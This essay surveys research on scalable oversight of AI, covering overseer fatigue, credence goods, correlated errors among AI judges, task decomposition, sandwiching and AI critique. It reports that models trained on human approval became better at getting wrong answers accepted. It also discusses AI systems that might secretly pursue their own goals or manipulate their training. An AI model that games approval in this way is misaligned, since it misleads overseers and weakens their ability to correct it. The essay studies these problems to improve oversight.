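In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human involvement. They sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue a goal while supervising an agent that produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them. They end up approving one request after another without much thought. As the agent does more of the work, they also lose the knowledge they would need to question it.

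Mitchell and colleagues also describe this as a "potential" feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, tired overseers will reward agents for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make later versions of the agent harder to supervise. The experiment by Wen and colleagues supports part of this, since training a model on human approval made people accept more wrong answers. But their evaluators had not grown tired or lost any skill, and nobody has yet measured the whole loop.

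Their paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. It draws on measurements of people who trusted wrong suggestions, studies of learning and critical thinking, and developers' own accounts of dull review work. This evidence makes the argument plausible, but most of it comes from people using AI as an assistant, often for less than a day. To test the main claim, researchers would have to follow people who supervise agents for months and compare their unaided work with that of similar people who don't supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues call for research of this kind.

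They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The reply is reasonable, but the Norwegian trial suggests that the effect might be small or temporary in some jobs.

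Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers ask for approval only where a decision needs human judgement, and present related steps together. They also suggest that employers give overseers breaks, stop rewarding them for speed, and plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether they catch them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance. Breaks and better-timed requests should help a tired overseer, but they do not teach a trainee the tax law needed to check the agent's work.

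### What the remedies cost

**Manual practice** is the obvious remedy for lost skill. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift or train on a simulator. But as AI improves, practice adds proportionally more work. Suppose that preparing a tax return takes five hours and checking the agent's draft takes one. If the partner prepares one return in twenty by hand, the total work on those twenty rises from 20 hours to 24. If better AI cuts checking to a quarter of an hour, the same practice raises the total from 5 hours to nearly 10, and a manager under pressure will be tempted to drop it.

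When overseers practise without AI, their clients or patients may be worse off. In Norway, inexperienced doctors found polyps in more patients when they had AI, so they could miss some when practising without it. The experienced doctors did no better with AI, so they could practise without it with little or no harm to patients.

The case for manual practice rests mostly on older research about forgetting. None of these experiments tested whether regular practice prevents people from losing skills to AI. The pilots' experience with faulty instruments suggests that what people practice matters, and that rehearsing a few familiar failures may do little good. A simulator is also limited to the faults its designers have thought of.

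**Rotation** moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. It can give overseers practice and relieve boredom, but it requires enough people who can do each job. The Polish centres had in effect already tried it, since their doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived. Detection still appeared to fall. There was no comparison group that used AI every day, so it is unclear whether alternating helped, but it was apparently not enough to prevent a decline.

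**Deciding first** means that overseers record their own answer before they see the AI's. This stops the AI's suggestion from anchoring their judgement and makes them think through the problem. Wu and colleagues found that people who worked longer on their own learned more, which fits this remedy, although the finding was a correlation and did not test it. Writing a full answer takes as much work as doing the task, which brings back the dilemma that Relins and Birks describe. A rough answer, like the pottery owner's note that her German warehouse should affect the return, takes much less. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, so firms would probably have to require overseers to decide first.

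The tax specialist could also write down her answers, though she doesn't need more practice. If later audits show that the agent was right in nearly every case where the two disagreed, her firm will know it can no longer rely on her judgement to catch the agent's mistakes.

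## How people supervise specialists whose work they cannot do

The clients of that tax firm hired the specialist even though they could never catch her mistakes. Patients let surgeons operate on them, boards approve accounts that most directors could not have prepared, and ministers act on advice from epidemiologists. Perhaps people can supervise AI systems in the same way. The blogger yondonfu argues in *Supervising unreliable experts* that organisations already get good work out of fallible specialists through reporting lines, peer review, exercises in which colleagues attack a plan, and reviews after something goes wrong. Supervisors also learn enough along the way to ask better questions.

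Suppose the pottery owner hires an accountant instead of using an AI agent. She still can't check the return, but she has other protections. The accountant had to pass an examination set by people who know tax. She can show the return to another accountant, or ask other potters how well he served them. If his mistake costs her money, she can try to recover it from him or his insurer. She can also ask him why he treated the German sales as he did. Each protection lets her judge something easier than the return itself, and economists and philosophers have studied how well this works.

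### Services that buyers cannot judge

Economists call the accountant's work a credence good, meaning a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. A shopper can judge a coat by inspecting it before buying and a wine by drinking it, but a driver whose car runs again after a repair still doesn't know whether it needed all the new parts. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that this worry continues after the customer has paid.

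A dishonest mechanic can replace working parts, do too little to fix the fault, or charge for work he never did. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) cites an American government survey estimating that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. It also cites a Swiss study of seven major operations, in which the average person was a third more likely to have one than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may be healthier, but the gap would also be expected if surgeons took advantage of patients who could not question them. People do manage to use experts they cannot judge, but they seem to get unnecessary repairs and operations as a result.

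### An experiment on keeping sellers honest

Dulleck and colleagues tested which protections help by having 936 students trade with each other for real money. In each group of eight, four students were sellers and four were buyers for all 16 rounds. In each round a buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be small or large, and only the seller could find out which. A small fix cost the seller 2 points and solved only small problems, while a large fix cost 6 and solved either kind. The buyer received 10 points if the problem was solved and none otherwise. Sellers posted a price for each fix, and buyers decided whether to buy.

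A seller who charges 8 points for a large fix earns 2 by doing it. If he does the small fix and charges for the large one, he earns 6. The researchers switched four protections on and off, in all 16 combinations:

- **Liability:** the seller had to solve the buyer's problem.
- **Verifiability:** the buyer could see which fix the seller had done, and paid the price for that one.
- **Reputation:** buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
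- **Competition:** buyers could compare four sellers' prices and choose.

Economic theory predicted that either liability or verifiability alone would let buyers and sellers achieve all the possible gains from trade. The table shows the share they actually achieved.

| | Neither liability nor verifiability | Liability | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reputation nor competition | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
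| Reputation | 27% | 72% | 30% | 71% |
| Competition | 13% | 92% | 34% | 88% |
| Both | 14% | 96% | 46% | 93% |

Liability made by far the largest difference. With no protections, sellers did the small fix for 53% of the buyers who needed the large one, and buyers earned less on average than if they had refused to trade. Verifiability failed because it keeps sellers honest only if both fixes are equally profitable, and sellers almost never set prices that way. Competition lowered prices and led more people to buy, but without liability many buyers still got a fix that didn't work. Even with no protections, 27% of sellers did the right fix in every round.

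Liability is weaker in real life than in this experiment, where the rules prevented sellers from leaving a problem unsolved. A real client has to discover the failure, prove it and make a claim. The buyers also learned after each round whether the fix had worked, whereas the pottery owner might not find out for years. The experiment probably understates the effect of reputation, since buyers knew only about their own dealings with a seller.

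### A novice and two experts

The pottery owner may also have to decide whom to believe before any harm occurs. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion she trusts enough to choose between them. He lists five kinds of evidence she could use.

A novice listening to two experts argue can't assess most of their claims, but she may notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. He warns that a quick, smooth reply is an unreliable sign, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce one without knowing more. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, which rejects Goldman's framing, agrees that a novice has little hope of settling the disputed question herself.

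A non-expert choosing between two experts can look at their credentials, but these depend on other experts' approval, so they are only as good as the field that awards them. Evidence of bias is often easier to find. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports paid for by non-profit organisations, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. Looking for bias doesn't help when both experts have something to gain, or when a whole field shares a bias.

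A specialist's track record may be the best evidence of expertise, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but everyone there will know on the day. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have some expertise. But track records can be hard to get. A juror, for example, cannot look up how often each expert witness has been right.

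Her remaining source is **agreement** from other experts, and here Goldman gives a formal argument. Suppose that experts X and Y both assert a hypothesis H. The weight of their combined evidence is

*P(X and Y assert H | H) / P(X and Y assert H | not H)*

which equals the weight of X's evidence alone multiplied by

*P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is true) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is false)*

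This last fraction is what the second opinion adds. If Y always repeats what X says, the fraction's top and bottom are both 1, so Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing by agreeing with X 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. A second opinion helps only if Y is less likely to agree with X when X is wrong than when X is right.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Researchers have less need to settle this in theory for AI systems, because they can measure how often two models are both wrong.

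### Learning to talk like a physicist

Goldman assumes that the novice remains a novice. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans describe a position between novice and practitioner, called interactional expertise, which is the ability to talk competently about a field without being able to practise it. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* compares it to fluency in the specialists' language. In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), Collins, Evans and colleagues regard it as the medium of peer review, review committees and interdisciplinary projects, in all of which people have to judge work they don't do.

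Collins learned about gravitational-wave physics by studying physicists who were trying to detect the waves, which are ripples in space and time. He began interviewing them in 1972, and for about a decade from the mid-1990s he went to almost every conference they held. Collins (2016) admits in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* that he could not do a calculation or help build the apparatus. To test what he had learned, a physicist put seven technical questions to him and to another gravitational-wave physicist. Nine others read the disguised answers and tried to tell the two apart. Seven couldn't, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

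Collins repeated the test in 2015 with eight new questions and more people. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers out of 32. They gave their fellow specialists an average of 27 and Collins 25. Astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department averaged 19, and social scientists who knew Collins's work averaged 17. A general scientific education evidently did little to help people answer specialist questions.

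Two social scientists without that background marked the same answers and gave the four groups between 17 and 20 points, so they could hardly tell a specialist from anyone else. Collins could tell them apart, but his ability was fading. He marked the physicists down on one question because he remembered an explanation that had been right ten years earlier and didn't know it had since changed.

An overseer might learn to judge a field without learning to practise it, but Collins needed years of close contact with practitioners to do this, and he lost some of the ability when he saw less of them. The tests also involved very few people, including one unusually dedicated subject. If firms replace practitioners with agents, overseers may have fewer people to learn from.

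### When the specialist is an AI system

**Credentials.** Developers often report their models' scores on professional exams. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 1,042 questions. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but when the models had to write their answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. The multiple-choice results still predicted which models would write better answers (rank correlation 0.94). An exam score can therefore help a buyer choose between models and still overstate how far to trust any of them.

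An accountant's reputation rests on the clients who happened to hire him. Testers can run an AI system through thousands of cases before anybody relies on it, and if the developer doesn't change it, customers use the same system that was tested. No human specialist could take such a test, so track records, which Goldman considers the best source of evidence about experts, could be much better for AI than for people. The test has to cover the kind of work the customer wants, and each new version of the model needs a new test.

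**Liability.** An AI model cannot pay damages or lose a licence. Its maker can pay, and a few makers accept responsibility, as the company behind the eye test IDx-DR does for its algorithm. The experiment with buyers and sellers suggests that such promises help customers more than a choice of several vendors does. But users of general-purpose agents may well have no such promise, in which case they bear the losses from the agent's mistakes.

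A model doesn't profit from skimped work as a mechanic can, but it may still need as much policing, because training can have an effect similar to a profit motive. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for human approval, the models became better at getting wrong answers accepted.

**Questioning.** An AI system will answer the same question twenty times, when most professionals would lose patience with the client. It can also review its own work as if someone else had done it. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers took 89 pieces of AI-written code that they had proved to be insecure and asked the model that had written each one to look for security problems. The models correctly identified 70 as vulnerable. This is a good reason to ask, though the result means less without knowing how often the models would also call safe code vulnerable.

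How right an answer sounds is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Manrique and colleagues found that the models whose written answers were more relevant to the question tended to be less correct, with a rank correlation of −0.46. Only about half of the laws and other legal rules the models cited were the right ones. Like the social scientists who marked Collins's test, a lay client would probably have trouble telling the correct answers from the incorrect ones. Fluency in a field's language was fairly good evidence of understanding in Collins's case, but it is weaker evidence for language models because they learn from enormous amounts of specialists' writing.

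### Do two models give two opinions?

An overseer can get a second opinion from another AI model in seconds, for almost nothing. Asking the same model again adds little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models estimated quantities, the errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.91 if both came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. Even the errors of different models were therefore far from independent.

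More capable models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, to say which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With *n* judges and an average correlation *ρ*, the number of independent judges that would give the same amount of information is roughly

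*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

which makes three of these judges worth about 1.4.

Goldman's fraction shows how much an overseer learns when two models agree. Suppose each model is wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, the second would repeat the first one's mistake 8% of the time, and less than 1% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, the second repeats the mistake about 60% of the time, and about 5% of the answers they agree on are wrong, which is only a little better than the 8% for one model alone.

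Disagreement is more useful. By the same figures, the second model disagrees with about 40% of the first one's mistakes and fewer than 4% of its correct answers. The experts in *EduPanel* caught a similar share of an AI system's errors but raised more false alarms. The tasks are too different to compare fairly, but a second model could easily be more useful than a veto by someone who doesn't know the field. It may be even more useful on open-ended work, where two models can be wrong in different ways and their disagreement shows that there is a problem.

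Other measurements vary, but they point the same way:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.
- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when independent judges would have been expected to share fewer than one.
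- In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from different laboratories had an average error correlation of 0.43 on 41 questions, which fell to 0.21 after a provisional rescoring. The answer key may therefore matter a great deal, since a faulty one makes every competent model appear to fail on the same question.

Buying a model from a different company doesn't guarantee an independent view. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a fact-checking system in which using an auditor from another model family did not increase independence. The system gained most from auditors whose errors differed most from the first judge's, regardless of who made the auditors.

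Better models may give worse second opinions on one another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the errors of more accurate models overlap more. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, which made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9. But the weaker models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

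An overseer might do better by choosing models that differ in more than brand. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a compression program to measure how much the writing of 38 models had in common. The most different pairs still failed together more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. Few overseers could run this comparison themselves.

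### A rowing club orders a booking system

Suppose the secretary of a rowing club, who has never programmed, asks an AI agent for a website where members can book boats. The site will hold their phone numbers and take payments. Dulleck and colleagues list software among their examples of credence goods, but the secretary can judge much of this website by using it. She can try to book the same boat twice, or cancel an outing and see whether the refund arrives. But she can't see whether a stranger could download every member's phone number.

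The agent's credentials are its scores on programming tests, which may have little to do with building a small club's website. Its reputation among other clubs will depend on what their secretaries could see, so a site that leaks data unnoticed may have excellent reviews.

She can get a second opinion. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) assumes that people like her will ask an AI system to review AI-written code. If she does, she should read the comments as well as the verdict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on program changes that looked plausible but were wrong. One of them, Claude Haiku, accepted 28 wrong changes, even though it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews.

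Of the 232 reviews that rejected a change, 216 included a demonstration, such as an input that made the program misbehave. A demonstration is the most useful thing she can ask for. She can't assess a claim that the site "lacks an authorisation check", but she can log out, paste in an address the reviewer gives her and see whether the members' list appears. In Goldman's terms, the reviewer has turned a claim that only experts could assess into one that anyone can.

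An AI reviewer can't know what a boat club wants from its software unless the overseer tells it. According to *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a reviewer from another model family is more independent, but without a written specification it is still checking code against code. Suppose under-18s may not book a boat without a coach. If nobody has written this down, the coding agent may leave the rule out, and the reviewer will have no reason to notice. The overseer can write down the rule without knowing how to program, and neither model could have supplied it.

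**Questioning** the agent takes only time. She could ask it what a stranger could do to the site, then ask again in a fresh conversation that contains only the code. The models in *Broken by Default* found most of the vulnerabilities in their own code when asked, but missed about a fifth.

**Liability** is the protection she is least likely to get from the agent, but she can buy some of it elsewhere. A payment company can handle the card details, so the club's website never stores them. To check whether the phone numbers are secure, she could hire a security firm to try to break in, under a contract that says what it will test and what it owes the club if it does the job badly. The firm would have a name and insurance, but she would still be relying on a specialist and could not tell whether it had looked hard enough.

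## Dividing a task into parts the overseer can judge

The rowing club's secretary cannot judge whether her booking site is secure, but she can see whether the members' list appears when she opens an address without logging in. Researchers have based several oversight methods on this difference. A task that is too hard for the overseer to judge as a whole may divide into questions they can answer, and together the answers may show whether the work is sound. This can fail if some questions are still too hard or someone combines the answers wrongly.

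### Questions within questions

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification. Suppose an official has to choose between two designs for a city's public transport. Nobody can judge such a design at a glance, and it takes years to find out how well it works. Under iterated amplification, the official asks several copies of an AI system narrower questions, such as which design costs less to maintain and which passengers each would serve badly, and combines the answers into a decision. The method is recursive, because the official can divide each narrow question in the same way. Developers then train the AI to reach the combined answer by itself. The improved AI can help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

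The experiments tested the training cycle with a hand-written program, instead of a human, dividing the tasks. The tasks were small puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that this gave no evidence about whether people can divide up real tasks.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried the idea with people. They trained a model to summarise novels, most of them far too long for a person to read for every judgement. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. At each stage, people compared the model's attempts after reading only the text it had summarised. Having people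 read the whole book first would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

For the final test, people did read 40 recent books and rated the summaries out of 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Some human-written summaries received the same scores, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human-written ones.

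Summaries of whole books scored lower than the summaries at any single stage, because mistakes accumulated. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. It is clear from the chapter, but not from the passage alone, that this is an invitation to dance, so the model reported a proposal of marriage. A person judging the next stage would see only that report. They could correctly approve a chapter summary as faithful to it, and the mistake would still end up in the summary of the book.

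### Sandwiching

To find out whether an oversight method works, researchers need to know the right answers even though the overseers do not. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra suggested choosing tasks at which an AI system is better than some people and worse than others. The less capable people supervise the AI using the method being tested, and the experts only score the result. This design is known as sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between that of the two groups. If non-experts can supervise the AI nearly as well as experts could, the method may also work on tasks that no expert can check.

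One reader of Cotra's proposal compared the non-experts to a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the contract should achieve but not how the law works, while the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner needs. The reader thought that centuries of practice had produced no good solution to this problem, and that an owner who also knew the law would usually get a much better contract.

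In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version. Some participants answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of them on specialised subjects. Others had five minutes to answer a question about a story of some 5,000 words that would normally take at least 15 minutes to read. Both groups could chat with an AI model that often made mistakes.

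| Share of answers correct | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than the people or the model did alone. Participants could use the model however they liked, and some divided the questions by asking whether each of the four answers was true, starting a fresh conversation every time. Some asked for definitions and facts before mentioning the question, and one explained that this avoided being "primed into believing false answers". For questions about stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. Nobody tested these habits separately, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

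The results cover only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues recruited five for each but left out the best one, who beat the model working alone and so did not count as a non-expert. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer would not. Even so, they were overconfident. On the exam questions where their combined vote had 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right 81% of the time.

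### Specialists who can rule out one answer

Some questions are hard to divide because answering them takes knowledge from several fields. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, instead divide the judging by field of expertise. A cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be able to say confidently that the problem is not the heart. A hospital can use many such statements to estimate how often an AI system's diagnoses are correct, even though a single statement doesn't identify the disease.

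Suppose the hospital has a set of cases, and the cause of each lies in the heart, lungs, kidneys or nerves. For each case, it picks one of four specialists at random and asks only whether the cause lies in that person's field. The hospital learns the right answer if the specialist says yes, and one wrong answer if the specialist says no. The AI then diagnoses the cases. Among those where the specialist said no, the hospital counts how often the AI chose the cause that the specialist had ruled out.

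Let *K* be the number of options, *A* the AI's accuracy, and *q* the share of these cases in which the AI chose the ruled-out option. When the AI is right, it cannot have chosen that option. When it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − *A*, it has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options. Because the hospital picked the specialist at random, each wrong option was equally likely to be the one ruled out, so the AI's choice matches it with probability 1/(*K* − 1). Therefore

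*q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)*

and, rearranging,

*A = 1 − (K − 1)q*

If there are four options and the AI chooses the ruled-out one in 10% of cases, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. The hospital would be wrong to conclude that the AI is 90% accurate, because the AI can avoid the ruled-out option and still choose another wrong one.

Yin and colleagues write the formula in terms of *r*, the share of cases in which the AI avoids the ruled-out option. Their estimate is (*K* − 1)*r* − (*K* − 2). With *r* = 0.90, this is 3 × 0.90 − 2, which is also 70%. The two formulas are equivalent because *r* = 1 − *q*.

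The specialist has to be chosen at random. If the doctors could choose which option to rule out, they might pick the least plausible one. The AI would probably avoid that option too, and the formula would overestimate the AI's accuracy.

Ruling out an option gives less information than naming the right one. If the AI's accuracy is 70%, 100 cases with one option ruled out give an estimate with a standard error of 9 percentage points, compared with less than 5 for 100 cases with the right option named. To get the same precision from ruled-out options, the hospital would need 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many cases, about 3.9 times as many here. The estimate also depends on the specialists being right. If each one wrongly said no to a tenth of the cases in their field, and these mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the formula would give about 64% instead of 70%.

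### How well the estimate works

Yin and colleagues first applied their formula to standard tests whose answers were known. On 300 questions from a medical licensing test, the average estimate from ruled-out options was 92.67% for GPT-5 nano, a small model that scored 92.66% on the full test. On a set of mathematics problems, the estimate for another small model was 48.4%, while its score on the full set was 44.2%. Estimates from ruled-out options varied much more from sample to sample than estimates from the same number of correct answers. Combining a few correct answers with many ruled-out options usually gave steadier estimates than using the correct answers alone.

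They then tried two tasks that resemble the work of specialists. In one, a model sorted medical abstracts by type of disease. Its accuracy was 68.8% when estimated from ruled-out options, close to the 70.4% estimated from correct answers. In the other, a model assigned Japanese companies' financial reports to one of 16 industries. On the original set of 496 reports, the estimate was 10.8% from ruled-out options, compared with 19.4% from correct answers. The estimate from ruled-out options was too noisy to be useful because there were too few of them. According to the formula for precision, with 16 options and an accuracy of about 20%, the researchers would have needed about 71 ruled-out options for every correct answer, and they had 15.

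No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the ruled-out options from the known answers, so the results confirm the arithmetic but do not show that cardiologists can reliably recognise what lies outside their field. Yin and colleagues note that real specialists may be biased or unsure, and that their fields may overlap. A patient may also have a disease that is not on the list. Every specialist would then correctly say no, and the formula would not apply.

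Unlike people asked to approve the AI's work, the specialists answer without seeing its diagnosis, so the AI cannot win them over with a persuasive explanation, as the models trained on human approval did. The hospital can also reuse their answers to test another AI system. But the hospital learns how reliable the system is overall, and only occasionally that a particular diagnosis is wrong. To check one patient's diagnosis, it should ask the specialist in the field the AI named.

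### Turning a large job into small choices

An overseer can also answer small questions before the AI starts work. In Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, the overseer is someone who wants a website but doesn't know how to specify one. The system divides the job into a tree of topics, with branches such as core functions, business rules and design. For each topic, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and also accepts "don't care" or "don't know". It then summarises the choices and revises the remaining topics to match. At the end, an AI model writes a requirements document describing what the website must do.

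Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 37 cases based on real websites. For each site, an AI model wrote a requirements document representing what the user really wanted. A second model, given this document, played the user and answered as a non-expert would. A third model checked what share of the requirements appeared in the new document. The researchers call this share the alignment score.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary chat | Small choices |
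|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline figure, a 54% improvement, compares small choices with ordinary chat for Gemini, where chatting produced a worse document than asking the user nothing. Compared with asking nothing, small choices improved the documents by 39% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and less than 4% for Claude. Even the best documents missed about a third of what the user wanted. The benefit seems to carry over to finished websites. When a coding tool built sites from the documents, an AI judge scored those based on small choices 0.656 and those made without questions 0.338.

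There is little evidence about real people. Zhou and colleagues hired one non-expert, who worked through 10 cases, and the score rose as that person answered more questions. The simulated user gave the same answer as human annotators 68% of the time, close to the 72% rate at which the annotators agreed with one another.

In one of the real user's sessions, small choices helped with some decisions but not others. The session was about a tool that warns website owners when their pages load slowly. The system asked how sensitive the alerts should be, what should count as "slow" and which regions mattered most. The user accepted the system's recommendation on the first two and made an independent choice only about the regions. A multiple-choice format does not give the user the knowledge to answer a technical question, and a user who always picks the recommended option leaves the decision to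 the AI. The resulting document also omitted a way for other programs to fetch the data, which the target document required.

The method works best for questions about what the overseer wants, because the overseer is the authority on those. The rowing club's secretary might forget to write down that under-18s need a coach to book a boat, but she would answer correctly if the system asked who may book. She would not have the same authority on how to store passwords. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system could build on an early misunderstanding, and that it is not meant for safety-critical work.

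### Parts that are still hard to judge

Bowkis and colleagues consider whether dividing a task could help people supervise AI systems that do alignment research. Most existing methods assume that a person can give a clear and correct answer to each part. But experts may disagree about some parts of a hard-to-supervise task. For example, researchers who want to know whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals might have to judge how much an experiment on a smaller, deliberately misaligned model reveals about the new system. The experiment may be easy to check, but its relevance is hard to judge, and misjudging it could make the researchers' whole conclusion wrong.

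Bowkis and colleagues point out that dividing a task still helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. How often this is true of alignment research is, in their view, an open question. A sandwiching experiment could test whether the parts are easier to judge, using tasks that are hard for non-experts but easy for experts.

### Correct parts, wrong conclusion

Their other objection applies even if the overseer judges every part correctly. Suppose a council wants to build a care home beside a river, and an AI agent divides the question of flood risk into parts. The home will flood only if the river wall, the mains power for the pumps and the backup generator all fail in the same storm. Engineers confirm that each has a one in ten chance of failing in a severe storm, so the agent multiplies the three figures and reports a risk of one in a thousand. But a storm strong enough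 to breach the wall may also bring down power lines and flood the generator, in which case the risk could be close to one in ten. The engineers' figures were right, but the agent combined them as if the failures were independent.

The same thing can happen with evidence, as with the ten safety studies that all rest on one assumption. Bowkis and colleagues note that the links can be hard to find, because a group of studies can be connected even if no two of them appear to be. For example, if three studies each have an even chance of being wrong, every pair can look independent, yet all three can be wrong a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth expected if the three were fully independent. The links can also change. If a new AI system learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it could not would fail at once.

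A reviewer could rely on a few important studies instead of combining hundreds, but if an AI agent chooses them, the reviewer is trusting its judgement about which evidence matters. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent design a few new studies that capture what the larger body of research found, then testing whether another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. This would leave people with less to read and fewer dependencies between studies to consider, but nobody has yet shown that it works. Engineers who assess the safety of complex systems sometimes draw networks showing how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These may also help, provided that the people drawing them know about the dependencies.

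### Which tasks divide well

A task divides well when someone can judge each part without knowing the rest and a simple rule combines the answers. Checking a mathematical proof divides well because the conclusion is valid if every step is. So does checking an invoice with 300 lines. Summarizing a detective novel does not, because a detail in chapter two may not seem important until the murderer confesses. Wu and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which one of a book's main themes is affection or resentment that builds up through details too small for any chapter summary to mention.

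It also helps if different people can judge different parts. Yin and colleagues give the example of a fault in a large software service. Perhaps no engineer understands the whole service, but each can say whether the fault lies in their own component, so together they can narrow down the cause. This works less well if the fault comes from how two components interact, since both engineers may correctly report that their component is working as designed.

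The pottery owner's tax return can be divided into parts that she or an accountant can judge. For each sale, the agent could ask her where the pot was when she sold it, where the customer lives and what they paid. She can answer these questions better than any accountant. An accountant could confirm once which return each kind of sale belongs in, and a program could then apply that rule to every sale. But if the agent never asked where the pots were stored, she could answer every question correctly and the German sales would still end up in the wrong return.

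## AI critics and AI debate as help for the overseer

A second AI system might have noticed that the tax agent never asked the pottery owner where she stored her pots. If it had told her, she could have confirmed the omission in seconds without knowing any tax law. Researchers in scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on work people can't assess unaided, hope this kind of help will let overseers judge such work. But an overseer who cannot judge the agent's work may also be unable to judge the second system's advice.

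### Critique, consultancy and debate

A **critic** is an AI system that looks for faults in another system's work and describes them to the overseer. Finding a fault can take expertise, but confirming one that somebody has pointed out often takes much less, as with the test for whether strangers can open the rowing club's members' list. Critique therefore depends on the critic finding faults the overseer would miss, and on the overseer telling real faults from imaginary ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that critics sometimes report problems that don't exist.

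In **consultancy**, one AI system argues for one answer, and in many versions the judge can question it before deciding. This helps if the consultant argues for the right answer or if questioning reveals that it is arguing for a wrong one. Experimenters often assign the consultant's answer and make it wrong half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. In open consultancy, the AI picks the answer itself, so a judge who always agrees is right as often as the AI is. Open consultancy is closer to how people use a chatbot, and it is a much harder baseline to beat.

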